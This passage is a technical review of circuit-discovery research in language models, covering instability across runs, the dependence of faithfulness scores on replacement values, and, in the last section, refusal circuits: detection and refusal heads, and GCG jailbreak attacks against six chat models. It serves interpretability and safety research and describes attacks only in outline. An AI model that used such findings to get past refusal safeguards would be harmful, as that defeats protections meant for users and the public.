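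Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did repeat the search. Using EAP-IG on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they compared counterfactual pairs with averages on the same prompts. For the Greater-Than task, pairs gave a 16-edge circuit and averages a 28-edge circuit, with a Jaccard index of 0.57. These figures imply that the larger circuit contains all 16 edges of the smaller one, as in the toy model, and that the index is below 1 only because of the 12 additional edges.

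On subject-verb agreement, the two circuits had 25 and 24 edges and differed by one. But both disagreed with the full model's prediction on about three-quarters of the prompts, compared with about a fifth for Greater-Than, so the match means less than it seems to. On IOI, averaging separately at each token position gave a circuit that shared only two edges with the one from pairs, though neither circuit reproduced the model well.

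Méloux and colleagues also varied the strength of noise corruption in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5. The edges that appeared important changed with the strength, and the overlap between circuits was most variable at around 0.2. They read this as evidence that changing the strength means asking a different question about the model. Some of the change may have a simpler cause, since very weak noise barely affects the output and leaves little difference for the search to measure.

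### Changing the prompts as well

Most studies of circuit stability vary the clean prompts as well as the counterfactuals, so a difference between their circuits could come from either. The largest of these studies, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a pure copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In the counterfactual, other random words replace the repeated five.

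They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the models' training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. The words in both prompts varied across conditions, but the kind of contrast stayed the same. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each model, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed a great deal. To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a strict core, the edges found in all five conditions. They added the edges specific to one condition, then measured how much accuracy rose on that condition's prompts and on the others'. Transfer efficiency is the gain on the other conditions' prompts divided by the gain on the condition's own prompts, so it is 100% if the added edges help equally on both.

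| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy kept by strict core | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

The two overlap columns are nearly the same. Circuits found with rare and common words differ only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches with equally common words. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches of a condition, but circuits from different searches worked about equally well on each other's test prompts.

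They report that a shared core, made up of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The strict core does much worse, as the table shows, and its performance falls as models grow. A larger model probably has more interchangeable routes, so five searches are less likely to find the same one.

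Evidence from activations supports the same conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the patched-in target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

In a plain transfer test, they ran a whole circuit from one band on another band's prompts, and the results were less clear. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits from common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. They attribute this gap to size, since the circuits from rarer words were larger and contained more of the other circuits' edges. That explanation is plausible. The gap did not recur in their second task.

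#### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

High transfer is informative only if the test can also fail. To check whether it can, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorized answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying and spared recall, while removing the MLPs from the same layers did the reverse.

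On these six models, the method clearly separated the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their size, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The control therefore shows that the tests can detect a complete split between two mechanisms in a four-layer model, but a partial split in a large model would be harder to detect.

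How finely researchers define the circuit also affects the result. If a test keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, instead of only the selected edges, accuracy can rise by up to 85 percentage points, so even a poor circuit may seem to transfer. The protein study kept or replaced whole components, so its transfer test was more lenient than one that keeps only the selected edges.

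#### Changing the replacement value in the test

In the main experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues filled the edges outside each circuit with activations from the counterfactual prompt. They later repeated the test on the same circuits with averages and zeros instead. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding one condition's edges to the strict core. In each cell, the first figure is for that condition's own prompts and the second is for the other prompts.

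| Model | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.2 / 9.9 | 11.5 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 30.4 / 28.2 | 40.1 / 38.6 | 12.7 / 12.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 45.0 / 43.4 | 36.1 / 29.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Pythia 1B | 51.3 / 48.5 | 42.7 / 35.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 75.6 / 73.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

With counterfactual activations, edges helped slightly more on their own condition, by 1.6 to 2.8 points, a statistically significant difference in every model. The advantage disappeared with zeros and was not significant with averages, so the paper treats it as a side effect of using counterfactual activations.

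The 160M model supports this reading, because its gains are large enough to compare under all three methods. The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Replacing activations with zeros reduced their accuracy to near chance, which left no gain to compare. Replacing them with averages gave an advantage of about 5 to 7 points in the three largest models. This was larger than the advantage with counterfactual activations but too variable to be significant, so there may still be a small real difference between conditions.

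#### How far the result extends

Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that copying a random word takes the same computation whether the word is rare or common. Their study therefore shows that circuits can differ even when the mechanism is the same, but not how often this happens on tasks a model could solve in several ways. They also treat an edge as the same at every token position and don't examine features inside components, so they would miss specialization at either level.

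They repeated the core analysis on subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a distracting noun. Across three bands matched for word length, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Only the 410M model had a significant advantage (1.9 points) on its own condition. This adds a second task, but again only word frequency varied, not sentence structure.

### Instability between runs

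Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits EAP-IG finds in GPT-2 small and two small Llama models vary when the data change slightly. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The average was 0.79 with freshly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

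Rephrasing the prompts appeared to change the circuits less than resampling the same prompts did. The comparison is not quite fair, because Méloux and colleagues had no paraphrases for subject-verb agreement, so the paraphrasing average covers fewer tasks. They suggest that individual edges fluctuate while the general mechanism is more stable.

Part of the instability is already present in the edge scores, before a circuit is built from them. When edges in GPT-2 small were patched one prompt at a time, without gradient approximation, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With EAP's gradient approximation, the variation was often larger than the average itself. When a search keeps only the highest-scoring edges, small changes in these scores can produce a different circuit.

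Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability, but better estimates or more data might reduce it. They also note that their measures count every edge equally and could miss a stable core. They measured overlap between circuits and each circuit's own error, so their results don't conflict with the finding that very different circuits can be interchangeable.

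Wu and colleagues reduced some of this noise with CEAP. If *z_k* is an edge's activation at step *k* of the *K* steps from the counterfactual input to the clean one, and *g_k* is the gradient there, EAP-IG and CEAP score the edge as

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (z_K - z_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (z_{k+1} - z_k)\, g_k$$

An edge whose activation moves by 1, 3 and 1 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1, changes the output by 2. CEAP gives it a score of 2, but EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 3.3. A second edge that moves by 3 at each step, with a constant gradient of 1/3, changes the output by 3 and scores 3 under both methods. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, even though the second changes the output more.

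Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects simply add up, and that EAP-IG doesn't always do so. In their experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia models, circuits found with CEAP on different samples of the same data overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. The CEAP circuits were not consistently more faithful.

### Templates with almost no edges in common

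With better scoring, circuits still differed between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in various templates. The prompts fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost no edges across groups. Templates also affected the circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and the circuits in Pythia 160M.

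They conclude that a model uses different circuits for different templates. Because there are unlimited possible templates, a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, and changing a known circuit may have unpredictable effects on how the model handles new phrasings.

Wu and colleagues compared one of Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers with an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well. The sparse model's circuits overlapped no more between templates than the ordinary model's, although more overlap might be expected because a model with few connections has less room for separate circuits. For closing quotation marks, the average overlap was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. For choosing what follows `else` or `elif`, it was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models, those with fewer connections had more overlap between templates, but they also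 had more overlap between the two unrelated tasks, so they may simply have been reusing the same parts for everything.

These coding results are weak evidence of separate mechanisms. An overlap of 0.31 to 0.39 is close to what Bayat Makou and colleagues found between circuits from repeated searches on their largest model, and those circuits were interchangeable. The near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small is stronger evidence, because circuits for prompts in the same group did match.

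Wu and colleagues report one transfer test, on a single pair of prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.13, which works out to 164 shared edges, about ten times as many as expected by chance. The score is the probability of verbs with the right grammatical number minus that of verbs with the wrong one.

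| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like …" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The second prompt's circuit mostly worked on the first prompt, but the first prompt's circuit made the model favor the wrong verbs on the second. Transfer between templates can therefore fail badly, though Wu and colleagues present this as an example, so we can't tell from it how often such failures occur.

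The template results and the word-frequency results are therefore compatible. GPT-2 small may well have one way of copying a word and several ways of matching a verb to its subject. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the sentence structure, and found in transfer tests that the circuits were interchangeable. Wu and colleagues changed the structure, and their case for separate mechanisms rests mainly on how little the circuits overlap.

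The counterfactual may also cause part of the split between templates. In the prompt about senators, it changes "senators like" to "senator likes" near the start, so the model has to carry the information across several words to the end. In the prompt about teachers, it changes only the last word, "parent", to "parents", so the information is already where it is used. Patching would then highlight the heads that move the information in the first case and largely miss them in the second. The agreement templates include both kinds of change. Running transfer tests separately on templates where the changed word comes early and those where it comes last would help show whether the two groups reflect sentence structure or the position of the change.

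## Whether faithfulness scores can decide which circuit is right

A faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and the replacement values used to test it. This matters when two searches return different circuits, because researchers usually trust the one with the higher score.

### The formula and its baseline

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write the usual formula as

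$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference, *C* is the circuit, *M* is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every part of the model takes replacement values. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit.

Suppose the full model's logit difference on IOI sentences is 3 and the circuit's is 2.4. If the replacement values come from sentences with the names swapped, the empty circuit's logit difference is −3 and the score is 5.4/6 = 0.9. If they come from sentences with three unrelated names, the empty circuit's logit difference is about 0 and the score is 2.4/3 = 0.8.

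This example holds the circuit's own output fixed, but changing the replacement usually changes that output too. With swapped names, the parts outside the circuit push toward the wrong answer, so the output of a circuit that is sensitive to them might fall from 2.4 to 1.8. That circuit would score 0.8 in both tests. A less sensitive circuit might output 2.3 in both tests, which would score 0.77 with unrelated names and 0.88 with swapped names. Which circuit scores higher would then depend on the replacement names.

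The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that it exceeds 1 if, on balance, the parts outside the circuit work against the right answer. In IOI, leaving out the Negative Name Mover Heads could have this effect. And if the replacement barely disturbs the model, the denominator is close to zero. With an empty circuit at 2.9, the circuit at 2.4 would score −5. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that marks such scores as invalid instead of printing a number.

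### Remeasuring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's without subtracting an empty circuit's logit difference from either, which effectively sets the baseline at 0. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
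|---|---|
| Activations from single three-name sentences instead of averages over them | Lower |
| Replacing edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replacing activations at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Averaging over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Using only sentences that name the subject first | Higher |
| Calculating a percentage for each prompt, then averaging | Much higher |

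The drop from averages to single sentences was statistically significant when replacing whole heads but not when replacing edges. The last change concerns only arithmetic. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 137.5%.

Some of these choices have a right answer. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so Miller and colleagues argue that a test should replace edges at those positions. That test gave the circuit a median score well over 100%. If Wang and colleagues had seen this score, they would have had reason to think the circuit was missing something. Miller and colleagues think Wang's team might then have included different edges.

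The circuit also matched the model much better on average than on individual prompts. The middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The extreme scores probably come from prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to 0. The wide middle range is a more serious problem, because a circuit can reach 87% by overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others.

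The sports-player circuit shows how much the baseline matters. The task is for Pythia 2.8B to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the model's activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model was never right, and neither was the circuit. They add that this doesn't refute the original study by Nanda and colleagues, which aimed only to find where the model recalls the athlete's sport.

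### When the score prefers the worse circuit

These shifts would matter less if all circuits' scores shifted together, because the best circuit would still rank first. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ranking changes. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit tends to preserve more of the model's behavior. Four of their tasks (IOI, Greater-Than, Python docstrings and predicting the letters of an acronym) use ordinary trained language models. Ten more use small models that other researchers trained to follow a known algorithm.

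Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores. The first, *F*, measures faithfulness on 100 prompts. It is calculated from the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The second, *Q*, measures behavior on 100 other prompts. For most tasks, it is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even when that answer is wrong. For Greater-Than, it is how often the circuit names a later year. They computed *F* with resampled activations, averages and zeros, but *Q* only with resampled activations.

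If *B* is the circuit with the better behavior and *W* is the worse one, the score misranks the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{and} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

A score unrelated to behavior would misrank about half of the pairs, ignoring ties.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues altered published circuits without using a discovery algorithm. They replaced part of each circuit, from one component up to 75% of the circuit, with randomly chosen parts of the model outside it, keeping the size the same. The table gives the percentage of pairs of circuits that the score misranked. "Published" pairs contain the original circuit and an altered one, and "altered" pairs contain two altered ones.

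| Task | Pairs | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Published | 4.4 | 33.9 | 3.9 |
| IOI | Altered | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | Published | 1.7 | 1.7 | 55.6 |
| Greater-Than | Altered | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | Published | 8.7 | 14.0 | 29.3 |
| Docstring | Altered | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | Published | 5.8 | 15.8 | 5.8 |
| Acronym | Altered | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

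With zeros, the score was no better than chance on Greater-Than. In the misranked pairs of altered circuits, the higher-scoring circuit produced a later year 25.5 percentage points less often than the other. On IOI, the score misranked the published circuit far more often with averages than with zeros, mostly when the damage to the circuit was modest. With averages, it misranked 25 of the 30 comparisons in which 5% of the circuit had changed, but none in which half had changed.

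The IOI result also depends on how *F* compares the predictions. When Geng and colleagues replaced KL divergence with logit difference, using averages misranked 9 of the 180 pairs involving the published circuit, while using zeros misranked 142. So neither can be called the safer choice for IOI in general.

#### Circuits from discovery algorithms

In the second experiment, Geng and colleagues ran four discovery algorithms 30 times each per task and compared the circuits each algorithm returned. On the four language-model tasks, even with resampled activations, the score misranked 13.2% of pairs for an edge-based version of subnetwork probing, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Pooled over the four algorithms, the rate was 18.0% with resampled activations, 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros.

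Changing the metric didn't eliminate misrankings. With resampled activations, logit difference misranked 16.4% of the circuit pairs and probability difference misranked 17.6%. Across the three kinds of replacement, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

Most of the mistakes with resampled activations were small, though. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of 5 points or more. On three of the four tasks, *Q* is based on 300 answers, from 100 prompts with three counterfactuals each, so a loss of 0.67 points is two answers. The rates include every difference in *Q*, however small, and a fresh set of prompts might reverse many of these pairs. With zeros, 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs had a loss of at least 5 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

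The two scores also measure different things. KL divergence compares all the probabilities a model assigns, while *Q* depends only on its answer. A circuit can match the full distribution more closely and still give a different top answer on a few inputs where the top answers are nearly tied. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and it probably explains some of the small reversals.

### Context distortion

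Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The circuit's components still compute during the test, but their inputs from outside the circuit have been replaced. In IOI, for example, a Name Mover Head might receive the right signal from the S-Inhibition Heads along with activations from an unrelated sentence. A circuit that is less affected by these mixed inputs may score higher than one that reproduces more of the model's behavior.

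This weakens a defense of averages from Gao and colleagues, who argued that strange values outside a circuit should hurt its performance much more often than help it. Even if such values hurt every circuit, they can change how the circuits rank by hurting some more than others.

To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs that the score misranked on both sets of prompts and whose circuits differed in *Q* by at least half a percentage point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the connections outside them to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, from 80% down to 5% of the eligible groups of connections, where a group contains the connections into one component. A selection counted as a repair only if the score then ranked the better circuit first on both sets of prompts.

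They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that involved resampled activations. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5% level was enough, and it typically consisted of the inputs to a single component. A replacement value taken from a real sentence can therefore still determine which circuit gets the better faithfulness score.

The experiment shows that the ranking is sensitive to the values outside the circuit, but it is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes. Restoring connections moves both circuits toward the full model, so the gap between their scores may become small and easy to reverse. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some reversals would be likely even if distortion hadn't caused the mistakes. Checking each repair on new prompts rules out reversals that occurred by chance on the first set, but not those made likely by a small gap and many attempts.

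Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. A useful control would be to apply the same search to pairs that the score had ranked correctly and count how many rankings it reversed. If that number were also close to 96 in 100, the repairs would provide little evidence about why the original rankings were wrong. The restored values may also supply information that the circuit could not have computed itself, and Geng and colleagues give this as a reason not to use restoration as a new faithfulness score.

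### A yardstick from one side of the dispute

Geng and colleagues judge rankings against a reference ranking derived from *Q*, which they always compute with resampled activations. They fixed this procedure so that every comparison would use the same standard. But it gives resampling an advantage, because a score computed with resampling uses the same kind of replacement as the reference.

Two equally small circuits for Greater-Than could differ in a single edge. The first circuit has an edge that signals that a two-digit number comes next, while the second has an edge that helps compare the years. When the activations outside the circuit come from another Greater-Than prompt, they still carry the signal for a two-digit number, so the second circuit does better. Replacing those activations with zeros removes the signal, and the first circuit may then do better. Measured by *Q*, that ranking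 would be wrong, but a researcher who wants the circuit to explain why the model outputs a number at all would prefer the first circuit.

The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zeros and resampling rank circuits very differently, but it doesn't by itself show that resampling is right. If Geng and colleagues had computed *Q* with zeros, resampling would probably have had the high rate.

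On the docstring task, the published circuit matches the full model's answer only 34% of the time by this measure. Miller and colleagues had already found that this circuit does much better in an edge-level test that uses average activations than in one that uses resampled activations. The low figure may therefore reflect the test as much as the circuit, which makes the docstring rates hard to interpret.

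Geng and colleagues defend *Q* by pointing out that the published IOI circuit scores 99%, the known circuits in their ten small models score between 97% and 100%, and circuits generally score lower as more of their components change. This is good evidence that *Q* detects damage, but it doesn't show that *Q* is neutral between kinds of replacement. They also say they have shown a failure to predict behavior, not a failure to identify the mechanism, since a circuit can give the model's answers without working the way the model does.

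The objection doesn't apply when the score and the yardstick both use resampled activations, but the score still misranked 13% to 24% of the pairs from discovery algorithms, though mostly by small margins. Together, the results suggest that a faithfulness score can usually separate a good circuit from a badly damaged one if the replacement is the same throughout. It is much less reliable for choosing between two good circuits, and it can't settle a disagreement about which replacement to use.

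### Models with known mechanisms

A more independent test would use a model whose mechanism researchers already know. Compiled transformers are such models, but Miller and colleagues found that even in these, the correct circuit depends on the replacement activations. Compiled models also differ from trained ones because most of their weights are zero.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 more realistic models, including the ten that Geng and colleagues used. They assigned each step of a known algorithm to a component of a new transformer, then trained the transformer to meet three requirements at once. First, it must give the right answers. Second, when the training procedure replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, the output must change as it would if the matching step of the algorithm had received that other input. Third, when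 the procedure does the same to a component with no assigned step, the output must stay the same.

The third requirement rules out cases where the model does part of the task outside the circuit. But it counts a component as irrelevant if swapping in its activation from another input doesn't change the answer. Resampling uses the same standard, so a component outside the circuit may still add a constant that the model needs.

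Gupta and colleagues also tested the finished models with other replacements. Only components in the known circuit affected the output when replaced with their averages, but other components also affected it when replaced with zeros. They suggest that either the circuits are not entirely true or zero ablation is unreliable. If the model needs a constant that averages preserve and zeros remove, that would explain the result. It would not show which reading is right, because researchers disagree about whether such a constant belongs in the circuit. The circuits' near-perfect scores on *Q* are also less impressive because the training rewarded nearly the same thing that *Q* measures.

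In these models, it is also clearer which components matter than which edges do. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the listed edges could leave out contributions that the original test preserved, so they kept every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit. This expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587. An altered circuit of the same size can lack some of those edges and still have everything the algorithm needs.

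#### How far the results carry over

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons to think the models are realistic. The models' weights have a distribution much closer to that of an ordinarily trained model than a compiled model's weights do. Their accuracy also changed more like an ordinary model's when ACDC chose which parts to remove.

The models are still very small, and each has only one algorithm, whereas a language model handles many tasks with the same components. Their training also discourages backup components, because if a second component took over whenever the first failed, swapping the first would not change the output as the algorithm requires. The benchmark therefore leaves out one of the main difficulties in testing GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, which has such backups.

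Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that fails on these models will also fail on large ones. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but EAP may be an exception. It did poorly on the benchmark, but it relies on gradients, and they found that the models had unusually small ones, perhaps because training continued until every swap gave the right result. EAP's failure may therefore come from how they trained the models. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them.

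Misranking was also less common in these models. With resampled activations, the score misranked 8.7% of the pairs from discovery algorithms, compared with 18.0% on the language-model tasks. The tasks, the sets of circuits and the number of ties all differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder trained models are. But it does suggest that success on the benchmark doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

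### Checks on trained models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a trained language model. Researchers can still run checks that don't require such a circuit.

One check compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 copying circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit scored better than all 100. This rules out the possibility that any set of edges that large would score as well. But two quite different circuits can both pass easily, as many of theirs did.

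Another check is to remove the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls the resulting score "kill" and sets it to 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as replacing every component under study. A circuit can have high faithfulness and low kill if other components compensate for its removal. *Sparse Transformer* found examples of this in a model trained on simple stories. With 20 neurons, 14 of 16 circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the right word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some words, the model evidently had another way to produce the same answer. Removal tests also require a replacement value, so they are subject to the same dispute.

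*MechRL* (2026) adds a third check, whether a new circuit contains the components that earlier researchers identified by hand. It argues that agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of the score, because those researchers were not optimizing it. This argument is fair, provided the earlier study used the same kind of counterfactual.

None of these checks shows whether a circuit contains one mechanism or several. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding (tracking which object is in which box). They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges.

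| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from mixed prompts scored as well as the specialized circuits on both tasks. Of its edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither, so a new, shared mechanism does not explain its scores. On addition, it and the addition circuit both scored 0.92, even though more than half of its edges were not in the addition circuit.

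## Whether findings on refusal, sycophancy and deception survive a change of contrast

Changing one name in an IOI sentence can switch the answer from "Mary" to "John" while the topic, grammar and length stay the same, so a researcher knows fairly well what has changed. Prompts for studying refusal, sycophancy and deception can rarely be matched this closely. For example, "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" and "Explain how to make a model using everyday items" differ by one word, but that word changes the topic, the harm in the request and the reply. A model will probably decline the first with a short apology and answer the second with a list of steps. If patching between them changes the output, the patched activation may have carried information about the harm, the subject of weapons, the decision to refuse or the form of the expected reply.

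The outcome is also harder to measure than in IOI, which has one right name and one wrong name to compare. A refusal can open with "I can't", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so researchers need a stand-in, such as the logit of a typical opening word or the activity of heads they associate with refusing. If the stand-in responds to something other than refusal, the patching result will reflect that instead.

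### Harm and refusal usually change together

A request can be harmful or harmless, and a model can refuse it or answer it. That gives four cases.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | It declines to explain how to make a bomb | A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal, works |
| Harmless request | It declines to explain how to kill a computer process | It explains how to make a model |

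Most patching studies of refusal compare a harmful request that the model refuses with a harmless one that it answers, so harm and refusal change together. A component that only detects harm and a component that only produces refusals will both differ between the two runs. Comparing a refused request with an answered one that is about equally harmful changes the response while holding harm roughly constant. Comparing a harmful request with a harmless one when the model refuses both, or answers both, changes harm while holding the response roughly constant.

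*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, for the finding in its title. If that finding is right, a study that uses only the usual contrast can't show whether it has located harmfulness or refusal.

### Swapping detection heads between harmful and neutral prompts

The bomb and model requests come from *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026). Chu and colleagues wrote 51 such pairs and studied six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, looking for two kinds of attention head. Detection heads attend from the last token of the prompt to the word that differs, and do so more strongly when that word is harmful. Refusal heads act while the model writes its reply, and were identified as the heads whose output points most strongly along a "refusal direction". This direction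 is the average residual stream over the replies to harmful prompts minus the average over the replies to neutral ones.

Chu and colleagues then swapped the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts of a pair, left everything else alone, and measured how much the refusal heads' output changed along the refusal direction. In the table, 100% would mean the swap closed the whole gap between the harmful and the neutral run. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which they attacked the model with GCG, a method that appends an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request. The column shows the share of replies that an automatic classifier judged safe before and after they doubled the detection heads' output.

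| Model | Neutral output put into harmful run | Harmful output put into neutral run | Safe replies under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% | 72% → 97% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% | 55% → 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% | 40% → 79% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% | 6% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% | 27% → 52% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% | 53% → 91% |

In five of the six models, the swap had a clear effect in both directions. Chu and colleagues conclude that the refusal heads depend on the detection heads, and that the two don't merely share a cause earlier in the model. That conclusion is sound because the experiment changed only the detection heads' output.

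Putting the harmful output into the neutral run always had a larger effect than the reverse. An OR gate, in which any of several groups of heads can signal that a request is harmful, would produce this pattern. Chu and colleagues don't discuss the asymmetry, but it suggests that they found only some of the heads that detect harmful requests.

Llama 3 is the outlier. Chu and colleagues suggest that its path from detection to refusal is more diffuse or partly bypasses the refusal heads. They also note that the gap between its harmful and neutral runs was much smaller than in the other models, which makes any percentage of that gap less reliable. The last column supports a bypass, because doubling the detection heads' output made Llama 3 much safer under attack even though patching had almost no effect on its refusal heads. In Guanaco, the patching effect was substantial, but the gain in safety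 was within the variation between runs. So the effect on refusal heads is a poor guide to how often a model refuses, and they did not measure refusals in the patching experiment itself.

#### What the refusal heads respond to

For three of the models, Chu and colleagues also recorded the detection heads' activity without patching, comparing harmful requests with math problems, hard exam questions, neutral requests and prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. The heads responded far more to harmful requests than to any of the others, which counts against the idea that they respond to difficulty or alarming words.

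It is less clear that the refusal heads' signal measures refusal. In Llama 2, the signal averaged 0.235 on harmful requests, 0.145 on OR-Bench and 0.148 on plain neutral requests. Yet in another test in the paper, Llama 2 refused 69.4% of a sample of OR-Bench prompts. If the signal measured refusal, it should have been clearly higher on OR-Bench than on neutral requests, unless Llama 2 refuses neutral requests just as often. A signal that measured harm would show much the same pattern. The comparison is rough, because the two OR-Bench samples may differ and the researchers took the signal at the last token of the prompt, before any reply. But it gives some reason to think that the patching experiment shows harm-related information passing from one group of heads to another, rather than a decision to refuse.

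Two further contrasts would help. The first would replace one harmless word with another, such as "model" with "kite". If swapping the detection heads' output still changed the refusal heads about as much as before, the detection heads would be responding to the word rather than to harm. The second would patch between harmless prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers.

Chu and colleagues tested stability by repeating the search on random subsets containing 80% of the original 51 pairs. The sets of refusal heads they found had a Jaccard index of 0.79 to 0.97. Any two of these subsets share about four-fifths of their pairs, so high agreement is unsurprising. The test rules out a result that depends on a few odd pairs, but it would not detect a confound present in all 51. The results table also gives no figure for the detection heads, which are the ones the experiment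 patched.

### Comparing ways of training a model to refuse

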